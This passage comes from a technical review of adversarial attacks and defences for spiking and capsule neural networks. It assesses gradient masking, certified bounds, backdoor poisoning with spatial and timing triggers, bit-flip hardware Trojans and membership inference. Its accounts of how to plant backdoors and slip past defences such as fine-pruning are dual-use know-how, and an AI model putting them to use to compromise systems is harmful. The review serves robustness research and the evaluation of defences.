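The example for MPD-SGR shows how this could happen. Changing the mean potential from −1 to −1.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 puts every potential 1.5 times as far from the threshold. If this comes from scaling up the weights, a perturbation also moves each potential 1.5 times as far, so within a single time step exactly the same neurons flip as before. The network is no more stable, but the training surrogate passes gradient through 32% of the neurons instead of 48%. An attacker could get around this with a wider surrogate. In Schmolli and colleagues' tests, the strongest single surrogate was an exponential curve, which never falls to zero.

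In reply, Jiang and colleagues reported that their network showed none of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples transferred from another spiking network did less damage than white-box attacks. Their network also coped better with random noise, which needs no gradient. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, it scored 53.0%, compared with 24.7% for a network trained with SNN-RAT's weight penalty alone.

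The noise result is the strongest evidence of these, because scaling up the potentials wouldn't produce it. The network seems more stable, at least against random changes. The checklist is weaker evidence because, as Popovic and colleagues pointed out, a weak defence can still pass it. One of the passes is also doubtful, because accuracy fell only to the 10% expected from guessing as the attack budget grew, whereas an unlimited attack should fool the network on every image.

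Jiang and colleagues also attacked their networks with two kinds of gradient, an ordinary surrogate and one based on firing rates, but reported the results separately. For a VGG-11 without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 17.2% with the ordinary surrogate and 25.5% with the rate-based gradient. Accuracy would have been lower if an image counted as correct only when both attacks failed, and it might also have been lower with surrogates of other shapes.

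For threshold guarding, the best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' own tests of its parts, on a VGG-11 and CIFAR-100:

| Added to SNN-RAT | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Threshold penalty | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

The threshold penalty alone raised accuracy under the one-step attack by 5.3 points but slightly lowered it under 40 steps. This is consistent with the penalty mainly making the gradient less useful, since a longer attack has more chances to correct a bad direction. The noise raised accuracy under 40 steps, but it makes each gradient random, so part of that gain may disappear if the attacker averages over the noise.

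In a separate test, Wang and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-16 with Auto-PGD and averaged the results over three random draws. After seven steps, accuracy was 18.9% with threshold guarding and 14.5% with the sparse-gradient penalty. After 40 steps, the two were almost level at 7.5% and 7.2%, both still above the 3.6% for plain adversarial training. Three draws is a small number, and accuracy was still falling between 20 and 40 steps.

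### Sparse gradients without a defence

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* also tested whether sparse gradients explain the apparent robustness of its undefended SEW-ResNets. The researchers replaced max-pooling, which sends the gradient to only one value per region, with average pooling, which spreads it over all the values in the region.

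| SEW-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 73.8% | 47.0% | 34.3% |
| Average pooling | 75.8% | 45.7% | 25.7% |

The network with denser gradients was two points more accurate on clean images but 8.6 points less accurate under PGD. The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR10-DVS. The study's explanation is that the gradients for the pixels and for the first layer's weights both pass through all the later layers, so zeros along the way hinder both the attacker and the training.

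That explanation is plausible, but the study's formal version of it doesn't hold. The proof divides an upper bound on the non-zero entries in the weight gradient by an upper bound on those in the input gradient, which doesn't give an upper bound on their ratio.

The study's check on gradient size doesn't rule out gradient masking, which could come from the encoding. These networks use phase coding, which writes each pixel value as a binary number and sends one digit per time step. Like thermometer encoding, this blocks the true gradient, and the study doesn't explain how its attack gets a gradient through this step.

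The researchers come close to conceding the objection, at least for undefended networks. They note that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results, and they call for stronger attacks on networks whose gradients are too sparse for ordinary white-box attacks to work.

Liu and colleagues' penalty has held up better. In the late-2025 tests of adaptive surrogates, switching from the training surrogate to the strongest attack cut its lead over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only from 14.6 points to 11.4. Weight regularisation lost more than half its lead, falling from 4.6 points to 2.0. A sparser gradient can therefore come with real robustness, but measuring that robustness requires attacks that don't depend on the training surrogate.

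### Bounds on spikes

*Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapted two methods of certifying robustness, originally developed for conventional networks, to spiking networks. Both compute bounds on the network's output.

The first, S-IBP, passes intervals forward through the network. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 0.25 has three inputs. One has a weight of 0.2 and certainly spikes. The other two have weights of 0.1 and −0.15 and may or may not spike, so the potential lies between 0.05 and 0.30. If this whole interval were below the threshold, the neuron would certainly stay silent, and if it were all above, the neuron would fire. Here the interval crosses the threshold, so the neuron is unstable. Its output could be 0 or 1, and the intervals for the next layer must cover both.

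The second method, S-CROWN, keeps more information by bounding each unstable spike s between two straight lines in the potential m. In this example the bounds are

0 ≤ s ≤ (m − 0.05) / 0.20

The upper line passes through 0 at the lowest possible potential and through 1 at the threshold. Similar bounds cover the reset, which depends on whether the neuron fired at the previous step. S-CROWN works backwards from the output to combine these lines into one linear function of the input. The minimum of this function is a lower bound on the correct class's lead over another class. If this bound is positive for every other class, no change within the assumed intervals can alter the prediction.

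The bounds loosen quickly because each unstable neuron can have either its full effect on the next layer or none, and because the uncertainty carries over from one time step to the next. Liang and colleagues therefore computed the bounds over three time steps, although the networks run for ten. They used the bound as the training loss, which made each pass through the data take 7.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

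They could train only with small perturbation budgets. They define ε for images as the full width of the interval, so a pixel's value can change by at most ε/2 in either direction.

| Data | Convolutional network: training ε | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 15 grey levels per pixel |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 0.6 grey levels per pixel |
| N-MNIST | 0.005 | 0.5% of entries, about 12 per time step |

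Liang and colleagues acknowledge that even these budgets aren't guaranteed. Their image networks use random rate coding, so a new run can in principle produce any spike train, including one outside the bounds. For event data, the method certifies the input only against changes to one randomly chosen set of entries. An attacker could choose any other set of the same size, and there are too many to check them all.

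The method is therefore a form of training. Liang and colleagues evaluated it with a gradient attack on 300 examples per dataset. On MNIST, an attack that raised the ordinary convolutional network's error rate to 50.7% raised the error rate of the network trained with bounds to only 13.0%. However, this training increased the error rate without an attack from 0.3% to 4.0%. On Fashion-MNIST the improvement was smaller, and under the weakest attack the convolutional network did slightly worse after training with bounds. All the networks had three or four layers, and the study did not test colour photographs.

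### Guarantees from random encoding

Rate coding randomises a spiking network's input, which prevents a guarantee for a single run but can provide one for a vote over many runs. Randomised smoothing, a method from conventional networks, adds random noise to many copies of an input and predicts the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty et al., 2024) uses the connection between this method and rate coding to certify spiking networks.

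A simple version of the argument shows how such a guarantee works. Encode the original image and the altered one with the same random numbers, so that a pixel spikes whenever its brightness exceeds the number drawn for it. If a pixel changes by 0.01, its spike differs between the two images with a probability of 1% at each step. Over all pixels and T time steps, the chance that any spike differs is at most T times the sum of all the changes, which is the ℓ1 distance. The probability of each class can't change by more than this. If the most common class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the vote is safe as long as

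‖x − x′‖₁ < (p₁ − p₂) / 2T

With four time steps and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the limit is 0.11, or about 29 grey levels shared among all the pixels in the image. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can make changes that add up to 96, more than 800 times as much. A more careful analysis can raise the 0.11 limit, but running the network for longer lowers it, since every extra step gives the attacker another chance to flip a spike. The vote also requires many runs per image, both to predict the class and to estimate the two probabilities.

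Random encoding can raise accuracy under attack well beyond what a proof covers. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, apparently on TinyImageNet, a VGG-16 with direct encoding kept 0.01% accuracy under PGD, while one with an encoding based on randomised smoothing kept 13.75%. The smoothing-based encoding lowered clean accuracy from 57.9% to 47.5%. The paper doesn't describe averaging the attack over random encodings, so the 13.75% may be too high.

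## Attacks through training data, memory and hardware

The attacks described so far alter an input when the network is in use. An attacker may also be able to tamper with the training data, the stored weights or the signals between layers. Some attackers want information about the training data rather than a wrong answer.

### Triggers and poisoned labels

A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. An attacker typically plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to a small share of the training images and changing their labels to a target class. For example, an attacker might put a white square on 500 of 10,000 pictures of road signs and label all 500 "speed limit". The square is the most reliable clue to that label, so the network learns to rely on it. The network still classifies pictures without the square correctly, so an ordinary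 accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

This procedure does not depend on how the neurons compute. In *BadSNN*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) added a small checkerboard to 5% of the CIFAR-10 images used to train a spiking ResNet-19. The trigger then worked every time, and accuracy on clean images was 91.1%, compared with 91.3% for a network trained without the attack.

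### Triggers that move

Event-camera recordings give an attacker more options, because a trigger can change from frame to frame. In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of trigger on spiking networks. They assume the attacker is a cloud service that trains the network for a client.

- The static trigger is a square in the same place in every frame.
- The moving trigger is a square that shifts by two pixels per frame.
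- The smart trigger moves around in the busiest part of the image and uses the polarity that is rarest there.
- The dynamic trigger is a faint pattern that a second spiking network generates separately for each recording and frame.

The attacks poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the training recordings. On N-MNIST, a trigger square covering 1% of the image could be enough, but DvsGesture and CIFAR10-DVS needed one covering about 10%. With a square of that size and 10% of the recordings poisoned, the static trigger succeeded on 100% of CIFAR10-DVS inputs in every position and polarity.

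Abad and colleagues also asked 25 people to pick the poisoned image out of four. On average, 50.6% found the static trigger, 73.3% the moving one and 84% the smart one, so the more elaborate squares were easier to see. Only 4% found the dynamic trigger when it changed each value by at most 0.01. But event frames normally contain whole numbers, so rounding the values would erase such a change.

Other triggers do work through a real event camera, such as the LED lights that activated a backdoor in experiments cited in *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026). Attackers can also divide a trigger between them in federated learning, where several participants train a shared network on their own data. Each malicious participant can insert part of the trigger into a different time slice.

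### Triggers made only of timing

*T-Backdoor* changes the timing of a recording instead of adding anything to the image. Its rate trigger plays the recording faster or slower, its latency trigger delays it by repeating the first frame, and its jitter trigger swaps fixed pairs of frames. With ten frames and one swap, the first and sixth frames change places. The attacker also gives the poisoned recordings the target label. The table gives success rates on CIFAR10-DVS.

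| Training recordings poisoned | Rate | Latency | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 75.7% | 52.2% |
| 2% | 100% | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the clean network's 71%. But the rate trigger in this test ran at a tenth of normal speed, which by the paper's formula makes all ten frames copies of the first. A defender could find such a recording just by looking for identical frames. The latency trigger also leaves at least two identical frames.

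Miah and colleagues report that jitter leaves all their spike statistics exactly unchanged, including one that compares the counts frame by frame. Swapping two frames with different counts should change that statistic, so the calculation presumably ignored the order of the frames. The result is therefore weak evidence about detectors that take order into account.

Wrong labels are another weakness, because anyone who checks the data can spot them. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by poisoning only recordings that already belong to the target class. Its most effective triggers squeeze all events into one of 16 time bins or move them into the first few bins. Each pixel keeps the same number of events, so the sum over time doesn't change.

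On N-MNIST, 59 altered recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set, gave a success rate of 100%. On CIFAR10-DVS, nine altered recordings gave 84% and 45 gave 100%. DvsGesture was harder to attack, with a success rate of 84% after the attacker altered 48 of the 97 recordings in the target class. Rotating the whole recording in time, which mostly preserves the gaps between events, succeeded at most 22% of the time.

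The attack sometimes lowers accuracy on clean inputs enough that an owner who knew what accuracy to expect would notice. Clean accuracy fell from 62% to 54% for a convolutional network on CIFAR10-DVS and from 93% to about 70% for a spiking transformer on DvsGesture, though it hardly changed on N-MNIST.

Riaño and colleagues tested only spiking networks, but any network that receives the separate time bins could in principle be vulnerable, as with the retiming attacks on trained networks.

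### A backdoor in the threshold

*BadSNN* introduces a backdoor attack that relies on spiking neurons. The attacker controls training and uses two firing thresholds. The network trains on all the images at the normal threshold of 1.0, and on a few images of the target class also at 1.5, so it learns to associate abnormal firing with that class even though the attacker changes no training images or labels. The attacker then delivers the network with a threshold between the two and activates the backdoor by altering the input so that the neurons fire abnormally. It isn't entirely clear why this works, because a higher threshold should reduce the number of spikes, but Miah and colleagues describe the trigger as increasing it.

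With a threshold of 1.10, a spiking ResNet-19 had 87.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best trigger succeeded on 82.7% of images. At 1.15, the success rate was 95.5% but clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, so the attacker has to set the threshold precisely.

Part of that success may come from ordinary adversarial perturbation. A separate network, trained using the victim's loss, generates the trigger for each image, and the paper doesn't test this method on a clean network. A simpler trigger, which raises all pixel values to a fixed power, still succeeded on 77.8% of images, so the backdoor itself seems real. But it doesn't carry over to all data. In later tests reported in *T-Backdoor*, its success rate was 8.4% on CIFAR10-DVS and 0.4% on N-Caltech101.

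### Borrowed defences

Most of the defences in these studies were designed for images and conventional networks. One of them, STRIP, blends a suspect input with clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly varies, because a trigger should determine the prediction for any blend. STRIP gave overlapping results for clean and poisoned event recordings in Abad and colleagues' tests. It detected at most 8% of the retimed recordings in *Temporal Poisoning* at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and usually did no better than chance.

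Artificial brain stimulation looks for single neurons that push inputs towards one class. It also flagged clean spiking networks, possibly because it relies on the shape of ReLU. Spectral signatures searches the network's internal features for unusual training samples. Static triggers on CIFAR10-DVS still succeeded 100% of the time against this defence, but it found all the poisoned recordings in some of the *Temporal Poisoning* tests.

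Fine-pruning removes neurons and then retrains the network on clean data. In its developers' tests on conventional networks, it cut one attack's success rate from 99% to 0%. Abad and colleagues found that pruning alone didn't work on spiking networks but retraining often did, though less reliably against moving triggers. An attacker who expects this defence can leave the last convolutional layer unchanged while planting the backdoor. On DvsGesture, such a backdoor succeeded 79% of the time before fine-pruning and 89% after.

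Retraining did worse in *T-Backdoor*, where even static triggers still had a 100% success rate on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS. The defender had only 500 or 100 clean recordings, which may have been too few. Across seven defence settings, three timing triggers and three datasets, the success rate stayed above 90% in 47 of 63 combinations.

One defence designed for spiking networks detects backdoors by looking for abnormal membrane potentials in the last layer. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that detection was near-optimal and that a companion method, which limits suspicious connections, cut attack success rates to as little as 2.81% on average. When Miah and colleagues tested the detector on their own triggers and older ones, it caught most backdoors on CIFAR10-DVS but none on N-Caltech101.

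A defender who checks event timing can easily find timing triggers. Riaño and colleagues' detector measures the share of a recording's events in each time bin and compares it with clean data. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it caught every recording with squeezed or front-loaded events and at least 93% of the rotated ones. They designed it for these triggers, so an attacker who preserves those shares might still evade it.

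Backdoors can also pass from a conventional network to a spiking network converted from it, as happened in a benchmark by Jin and colleagues that Lin and Sengupta cite. Anyone who converts a downloaded network should therefore check the original for backdoors first.

### Flipped bits in stored weights

A chip stores each weight as a row of bits. An attacker can flip some of these bits with a laser or with a program that repeatedly accesses neighbouring memory cells. For example, an eight-bit weight of 3 is stored as 00000011, and flipping the first bit changes it to −125 in the usual format for signed numbers.

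A few well-chosen bit flips can damage a network whose weights tolerate many random ones. *NeuroAttack* (Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients to choose the flips. It takes the weight with the largest gradient, flips the bit that lowers accuracy most, then sets that weight aside and repeats. About 30 flips ruined two networks trained on MNIST, one of which has about 19 million bits of weights. Four flips cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 79% to about 10%.

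*NeuroAttack* keeps the bit flips switched off until the attacker needs them, because an owner would soon notice a permanently broken network. A malicious supplier adds a tiny circuit to each targeted bit that can pass on either the bit or its opposite. These circuits all switch when the output of one chosen neuron exceeds a limit, and the attacker designs an input pattern that drives the neuron above it. Each targeted bit needs 18 extra transistors, in addition to the circuit that checks the neuron. On CIFAR-10, the pattern activated the hardware Trojan on all 10,000 test images, while only four images activated it without the pattern. Success depends on which neuron is chosen. The pattern for a neuron in the second layer of an MNIST network worked on only 7,585 of 10,000 images.

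The paper's title presents this as an attack on spiking networks, but the paper reports no separate results for them. Venceslai and colleagues argue that the results carry over through conversion. This is plausible for the bit flips, since a converted network uses essentially the same weights. It is less certain that the trigger would still work, because the circuit would have to count spikes. In the CIFAR-10 network, the pattern raises the chosen neuron's output to 0.23, and the limit is 0.13. If an output of 1 means a spike at every step, the difference is only about five spikes over the study's 50 time steps. An attacker might also flip bits in the thresholds and leak factors that spiking chips store, but the study doesn't test this.

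### Capsule networks split across devices

Small devices sometimes share the work of one network, with each device computing some of the layers and passing its feature maps to the next device. A malicious device can alter these maps without changing the input image. Adeyemo, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration*, tested this attack on MNIST with a capsule network and three convolutional networks, one of which, ConvNet, has the same number of parameters as the capsule network (8.2 million).

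They used two attacks. An attacker who knows only one layer adds random noise to part of its output, while one who also knows the later layers adds a perturbation computed with FGSM. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Disturbance | Capsule | LeNet | Mini-VGG | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on 75% of values, first layer | 92.3% | 99% | 96.7% | 97% |
| Random noise on 75% of values, last layer | 2% | 4.8% | 27% | 4% |
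| FGSM, first layer | about 9% | 89.1% | 73.8% | 82% |
| FGSM, last layer | 18.9% | 75.4% | 86% | 1% |

The last-layer results reveal little about architecture, because a device that computes the final output can simply output a wrong class. Some of them are also odd, because random noise contains no information about the correct class and so should leave accuracy near 10% with ten classes, not 2%.

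The first-layer results under FGSM are more informative, and the capsule network did much worse than the others there. Adeyemo and colleagues call it the weakest of the four under this attack, although ConvNet has the lowest single figure. But they don't state the size of the perturbation, and the same size is a relatively larger change in a layer whose values span a smaller range. The number of values also matters, because many small changes add up, as in the linear example from 2014, and the first layer of the standard capsule network outputs 102,400 values. The gap could therefore come from the wide first layer and not from capsules or routing.

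The backdoor studies above used only spiking networks, so they provide no evidence about capsule networks. Routing is not an obvious defence, since training can make a capsule network produce votes that agree on the target class whenever the trigger appears.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a network on patients with a certain illness, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Networks often give more confident answers on examples they trained on, so in the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" when the confidence is high. In the original version, the attacker trains several imitation networks, known as shadow models, to learn how confidence differs between members and non-members. *Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural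 Networks* (2026) describes later attacks that used fewer shadow models or worked without confidence scores. It also notes that overfitting is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy on members and on non-members. An attacker who correctly identifies 70% of members and 60% of non-members scores 65%, while random guessing scores 50%.

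*Membership Privacy Evaluation in Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) ran eight attacks, seven of them modelled on attacks against conventional networks. Spiking networks were more vulnerable than conventional ones when both were trained on event data, with the attacks' balanced accuracy up to 10% higher.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Spiking Neural Networks*, Guan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) concluded that spiking networks are about as exposed as conventional ones. Earlier work had suggested that discrete spikes might protect privacy, but they found that any such protection weakens as the number of time steps grows. They also strengthened a black-box version of the attack by randomly dropping parts of the input.

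Coarse outputs could explain the effect of time steps. An output neuron that runs for four steps can have only five firing rates, which hides small differences in confidence, while one that runs for 100 steps can have 101. If this explanation is right, using few time steps hides those differences from simple attacks but does not remove what the network has memorised, and an attacker could recover part of the hidden signal by querying many altered copies of a record.

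## Direct comparisons of the three architectures and transfer of attacks between them

A 2023 book chapter surveys the security of all three architectures and concludes that capsule networks resist attack better than conventional networks of similar depth and size, and that spiking networks are inherently more robust than non-spiking ones. It doesn't rank capsule and spiking networks against each other, and its evidence couldn't support a ranking, because the capsule result comes from a black-box attack on two traffic signs and the spiking result from PGD on MNIST with the implausibly large budgets discussed earlier.

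The chapter's sources only weakly support its conclusion about capsules. It cites Michels and colleagues as agreeing, but they found that capsule networks are not generally more robust. It also cites Gu and colleagues, probably for one of their two studies of affine transformations, since it cites their vote attack separately. Neither study suggests that capsules resist attack. Even for the traffic signs, Marchisio and colleagues rated the capsule network as only comparable to the deeper VGGNet.

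No published study seems to have run the same adversarial attack on all three architectures with the same data. Marchisio and colleagues came closest when they reused the greedy black-box attack from the traffic-sign experiments on a spiking and a conventional network in *Is Spiking Secure?*. However, they attacked the capsule network on traffic signs and the spiking network on a single handwritten digit, so the results can't be compared.

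### A spiking capsule network under random noise

One study, *Spiking CapsNet* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021), tests all three architectures on the same images, but with random noise instead of an attack. Its capsule network is built from spiking neurons, has the same layers as the 2017 capsule network and runs for five time steps. It omits the squashing function and the softmax because firing rates already lie between 0 and 1.

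Routing in this network depends on the order of spikes. Each spike from a lower capsule leaves a trace that starts at 1 and decays, to about 0.5 after one step and 0.14 after three. When a neuron in a class capsule fires, the routing weight c changes by

Δc = η(x − χ)

where x is the current trace, χ a fixed offset and η a learning rate. The connection therefore gets stronger if the lower capsule fired just before the class capsule, and weaker if it fired long before or not at all.

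Zhao and colleagues trained two versions. One scores each class by the length of its capsule, computed from membrane potentials, and the other passes the output spikes through a fully connected layer. They then added either Gaussian noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white.

| Data and output | Clean | Salt-and-pepper, 10% | 30% | 50% | Gaussian, 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
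| MNIST, capsule length | 98.3% | 96.4% | 77.4% | 51.1% | 97.8% | 88.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.2% | 96.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% | 98.8% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, capsule length | 87.9% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 52.4% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 91.1% | 82.4% | 50.4% | 26.6% | 89.5% | 70.1% |

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested a conventional LeNet, an ordinary capsule network, a spiking network trained with backpropagation and a converted spiking network. The results for these four appear only as curves. On MNIST, their accuracy fell steeply between 20% and 40% salt-and-pepper noise, and on Fashion-MNIST they hardly worked above 30% noise. The researchers concluded that the spiking capsule network was the most robust overall, although the spiking network trained with backpropagation also did well on MNIST under weak Gaussian noise.

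Some of this advantage depends on how the network produces its answer. The two versions differ by 26 points at 50% salt-and-pepper noise on Fashion-MNIST, although they have the same capsules and routing. The paper also describes the network as always keeping more than 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under Gaussian noise. That can be true only of the version that uses capsule length, because the other fell to 39.0% at a noise level of 0.5 and 24.1% at 0.7. The noise level is ambiguous because it is given as a variance in the text and a standard deviation in the table.

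The ranking changed on AffNIST, the set of transformed digits. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training at 97%, 98% and 99% accuracy, the spiking capsule network scored 71.8%, 76.3% and 83.2% on AffNIST, while the spiking and conventional convolutional networks reached at most 67.4%, 71.1% and 76.4%. The ordinary capsule network did better than all three. Adding spikes to capsules thus seemed to help with noise but hurt with affine transformations, so the more robust design differed between these two tests even though neither involved an attacker.

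### Why noise tests say little about attacks

Random noise can do less harm than a much smaller adversarial perturbation, as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example showed. If pixels range from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a 28×28 image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 before clipping. Noise at that level reduced the MNIST accuracy of the fully connected version of the spiking capsule network by only 0.4 points. In Michels and colleagues' tests, the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack moved images an average distance of only 1.40 to make a convolutional network predict a chosen wrong class, and 1.82 for a capsule network.

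This noise typically moves the image by only 0.1 in any single direction, including the one an attacker would choose. If the nearest class boundary is flat and 0.5 away, the noise would have to reach five standard deviations toward the boundary to cross it, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. An attacker who knows the direction needs a change of 0.5, less than a fifth of the noise's total length.

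If a second network had its boundary at a distance of 1.0, an attack would need a perturbation twice as large, but both networks would score almost 100% under this noise. Stronger noise could distinguish them if all boundaries were flat. Real boundaries are curved, so a network can tolerate noise in nearly every direction and still have a wrong class very close by in another.

An attack on the spiking capsule network would also face the obstacles of both spiking and capsule designs. The network is trained with a rectangular surrogate gradient of half-width 0.5, and rectangular surrogates produced weak attacks on other spiking networks. The gradient would also have to pass through routing. A low success rate for ordinary PGD would therefore be hard to interpret. An attack that averages the votes and tries several surrogates would be a better start.

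### Transfer between capsule and convolutional networks

Testing each network on adversarial examples made for the other doesn't require the target network's gradient, and it shows whether the two architectures fail on the same images. However, it doesn't replace a direct attack.

Michels and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for their capsule network on their convolutional network, and vice versa. The two networks had nearly equal clean accuracy. Each row of the results table is labelled with only one network, which is probably the one under test. The caption calls the universal attack's figures accuracy, but they fit the paper's text only if they are fooling rates. On this reading, the fooling rates are as follows.

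| Attack | Made on → tested on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | Capsule → convolutional | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| CW | Convolutional → capsule | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Boundary | Capsule → convolutional | 8.8% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| Boundary | Convolutional → capsule | 14.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% | 26.1% |
| DeepFool | Capsule → convolutional | 4.3% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
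| DeepFool | Convolutional → capsule | 0.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| Universal | Capsule → convolutional | 4.9% | 20.4% | 35.0% | 25.9% |
| Universal | Convolutional → capsule | 38.2% | 25.7% | 53.4% | 47.2% |

CW, DeepFool and the boundary attack search for the smallest change that fools the first network, so they stop just past its decision boundary. A second network with a slightly different boundary usually still gives the right answer. For CW, the attack must also make the second network output the attacker's chosen class to count as transferring.

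Even the low rates may be overstated, because the paper doesn't say whether they exclude images that the second network misclassified without an attack. The convolutional network misclassified 11.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the same as its fooling rate on DeepFool examples from the capsule network, so those examples may have had almost no effect.

Universal perturbations transferred best, especially from the convolutional network to the capsule network. Their size doesn't explain this, because those made on the convolutional network were smaller. On SVHN, perturbations from the convolutional network with an average length of 2.46 fooled the capsule network on 53.4% of images. When Michels and colleagues used the capsule network's own gradients, they needed an average length of 8.59 to bring its accuracy below 50%. The black-box attack therefore worked with much smaller perturbations than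 the white-box attack, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The capsule network's apparent resistance to universal perturbations on SVHN came mostly from the white-box attack's poor search for them.

*RobCaps* reports almost no transfer for the CW attack. Marchisio and colleagues made 500 targeted adversarial examples on DeepCaps and 500 on the residual network ResNet20, then tested each set on the other network. The table gives each network's accuracy on the other's examples.

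| Data | ResNet20, on examples from DeepCaps | DeepCaps, on examples from ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 89.2% |

DeepCaps had a clean accuracy of 95.3% on traffic signs and 91.5% on CIFAR-10, so the transferred examples did not reduce its accuracy on the signs and reduced it by about two points on CIFAR-10. The study takes ResNet20's slightly lower accuracy as a sign that it is less robust. But on both datasets, the examples made on DeepCaps and tested on ResNet20 had about three times the average distortion of those made on ResNet20. With 500 images per test, a gap of 2.4 points could also be due to chance.

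The PGD results in *RobCaps* are better evidence. On MNIST, adversarial examples generated on ResNet20 harmed DeepCaps more than those generated on DeepCaps harmed ResNet20, but on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 DeepCaps was more robust, just as in the white-box tests. Poor gradients in DeepCaps can't easily explain this advantage, since they would weaken the examples used against ResNet20. Each network faced a different set of examples, so it would be fairer to attack both with examples from a third network.

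In the vote-attack study, 97.5% of PGD examples generated on ResNet-18 also fooled a capsule network built on the same convolutional layers. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its examples usually end up well past the decision boundary. A high transfer rate under PGD is therefore consistent with a low one under CW.

### Transfer between spiking networks, convolutional networks and transformers

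Xu and colleagues measured transfer among twelve CIFAR-10 models: six spiking networks, three convolutional networks and three vision transformers. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly and ran FGSM, PGD, a momentum version of PGD and Auto-PGD at ε = 0.031. They used the arctangent surrogate gradient for attacks on spiking networks. The table gives the highest fooling rate among the four attacks for some of these models. Rows show the models used to generate the adversarial examples, and columns show the models tested on them.

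| Made on | SEW-ResNet (spiking) | VGG-16, spike-trained | VGG-16, converted | VGG-16, conventional | BiT (convolutional) | ViT-L (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet | – | 19.3% | 17.1% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, spike-trained | 15.3% | – | 46.6% | 44.0% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| VGG-16, converted | 13.6% | 42.4% | – | 73.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| VGG-16, conventional | 14.4% | 65.4% | 98.6% | – | 21.5% | 10.9% |
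| ResNet-20, conventional | 15.2% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 13.7% |
| BiT | 8.5% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 6.1% | – | 12.3% |
| ViT-L | 8.1% | 10.0% | 14.1% | 9.9% | 44.2% | – |

Conversion gives almost no protection from an attacker who has the original network. Examples made on the conventional VGG-16 fooled the converted version on 98.6% of images. That is more than the direct attack achieved, so the white-box results for the converted network are too favourable. (The size of that gap is unclear. The transfer experiment gives 57.6% for the direct attack, but in the same paper Auto-PGD with the same surrogate and budget reaches 94.1%.)

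Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer well between convolutional and converted spiking networks but not between convolutional and spike-trained ones. SEW-ResNet fits this conclusion well, but the spike-trained VGG-16 does not, since it misclassified about two-thirds of the adversarial examples generated on either conventional network in the table.

The same data help to explain why Sharmin and colleagues found in 2019 that spiking networks lost less accuracy than conventional ones under black-box attack. When the adversarial examples come from ResNet-20, the fooling rate is 67.2% for the spike-trained VGG-16 and 82.2% for the conventional VGG-16. When they come from SEW-ResNet, the rates are nearly equal, at 19.3% and 19.6%. The spiking network's advantage therefore depends partly on which network the attacker uses to generate the examples.

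Transfer was also low between spiking networks and transformers. No transformer misclassified more than 10.1% of the adversarial examples from any spiking network. Transfer can also be low between two non-spiking networks. Only 6.1% of examples from BiT fooled the conventional VGG-16, although both are convolutional. BiT was pretrained on a much larger set of photographs and used a different image size, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains its low transfer with spiking networks. The transformers may differ from the small CIFAR-10 networks for similar reasons.

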